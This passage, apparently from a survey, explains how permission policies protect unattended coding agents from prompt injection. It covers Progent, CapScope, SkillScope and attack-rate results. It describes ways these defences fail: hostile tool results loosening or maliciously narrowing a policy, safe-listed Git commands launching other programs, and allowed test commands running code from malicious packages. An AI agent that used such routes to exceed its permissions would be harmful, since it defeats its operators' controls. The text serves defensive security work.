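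A fixed rule gives the same result however often the agent retries. If the rule excludes the payroll repository, the tenth attempt to read it through the restricted tool fails like the first. But a fixed rule permits any harmful action that meets its conditions. A rule that lets the agent open pull requests allows one that contains a malicious package, whereas a model might detect that the package is unrelated to the project.

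For an unattended run, it makes sense to have fixed rules set the outer limits and a model check for suspicious calls within them. The model should be able to refuse a call that the rules allow, but not allow one that they forbid. If the model makes a mistake, it can block legitimate work or miss an attack, but it can't give the agent new authority.

### Can hostile text change the policy?

Text that misleads the agent can also mislead a model that writes its policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen its restrictions.

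Progent has two defences against this. A model first decides whether the policy needs changing, based on the tool call but not the result. A model reads the result and writes a new policy only if the first step finds that a change is needed. The solver then catches any expansion, however persuasive the text was. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at the policy writer, including an automated search, and approved every expansion in these tests. The attacks succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary ones. This is encouraging, but three attacks designed by a defence's own developers are a limited test, given how many published defences Nasr and colleagues later broke.

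The solver's check also lets every reduction in permissions through, and a reduction can be wrong. Suppose the policy lets the agent message anyone on Slack, and the system then tries to restrict it to the user's own account. If an attacker controls the text that supplies the account name, the new policy could allow messages only to the attacker and block those to the user. The solver would accept this policy because the attacker was already a permitted recipient, so the agent would gain no new authority.

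A team with a scheduled job can avoid this problem by having a model draft the policy during the day, from the job's instructions alone. A maintainer then reviews the policy and stores it where the agent can't change it, and no model revises it when the job runs at night.

The team can also check whether each permission is necessary by removing it, running the job again and seeing whether the job still succeeds. Wu and colleagues' system does this with suspicious actions in agent skills, then changes the skill so that unneeded actions run only when a task calls for them. This reduced the number of over-privileged actions by 88.6%, and every legitimate task in the test still succeeded. A rarely used permission could look unnecessary in a few trial runs, so the team should include unusual nights, such as one with a security fix.

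### What can a rule say about a shell command?

Rules on arguments work well when a tool does one thing and its arguments describe that thing. A coding agent's most important tool, the one that runs commands, usually isn't like this. *Authority Is Not a String* describes CapScope, which is built on Pi, an open-source coding agent whose four built-in tools read files, write files, edit files and run commands. The command tool takes a single piece of text, which can start any program on the machine. Limiting the file-reading tool therefore achieves little if the agent can read the same file with a command.

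CapScope runs commands through a wrapper that recognises common programs for reading and searching files, such as grep and find, so the harness can treat those commands as reads and apply the same limits as it does to the file tool. This is useful, but a wrapper only helps with programs whose behaviour it accounts for. That is hard to get right, as Novee showed when it found that a Git command on Claude Code's lists of safe commands could start another program.

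Allowing only exact commands is stricter, but an allowed command can still start something harmful, as in the 0DIN demonstration. If the nightly job permitted only the project's test command, that command would still run code from any package the agent had just updated.

The operating system and the firewall therefore have to set the limits for commands. These limits are less precise than a rule on one file in one repository, but they apply to every program the command starts. Argument rules are still useful for tools that run elsewhere, such as on an MCP server behind a gateway, if the shell can't access that server's token.

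Progent's design reflects this difference. Developers can install it as a proxy between an existing agent and its MCP servers. Shi and colleagues say the proxy can't protect tools built into the agent, which in a coding agent usually include the shell. Developers can protect those tools by adding Progent to the agent's code, but the rule for the shell would still have to evaluate a piece of text.

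### Results from office tasks and from coding

Most of the measurements come from tasks that don't involve programming.

| Work | What the researchers tested | How close it is to a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, and the later test of labels | Simulated tools in eight fields, including coding | Coding requests, but no real repository or shell |
| Progent | Banking, Slack, travel and office work in AgentDojo, and ten kinds of agent in ASB | Includes the coding agent OpenHands, but on AgentDojo's tasks |
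| Causal gating | Synthetic email, calendar and file tasks | No programming |
| SkillScope | Skills from public marketplaces | Real code and instructions, some of it for work on repositories |

A request for an office task often includes the details needed to limit the agent's access. For example, a request to email Alice identifies the tool and the recipient, so a model can write a narrow policy from one sentence. A request to fix a failing test doesn't identify the file to change or the commands to run, so a policy written in advance would probably have to be broader or block more legitimate work. Progent's 1.0% therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate for a coding agent with a shell.

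The age of the models also affects these numbers. The main Progent tests used GPT-4o, which followed many of the injected instructions without protection. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it. Newer models may have an even lower rate without protection, so a policy would prevent fewer attacks, but it would also limit the damage from the model's ordinary mistakes.
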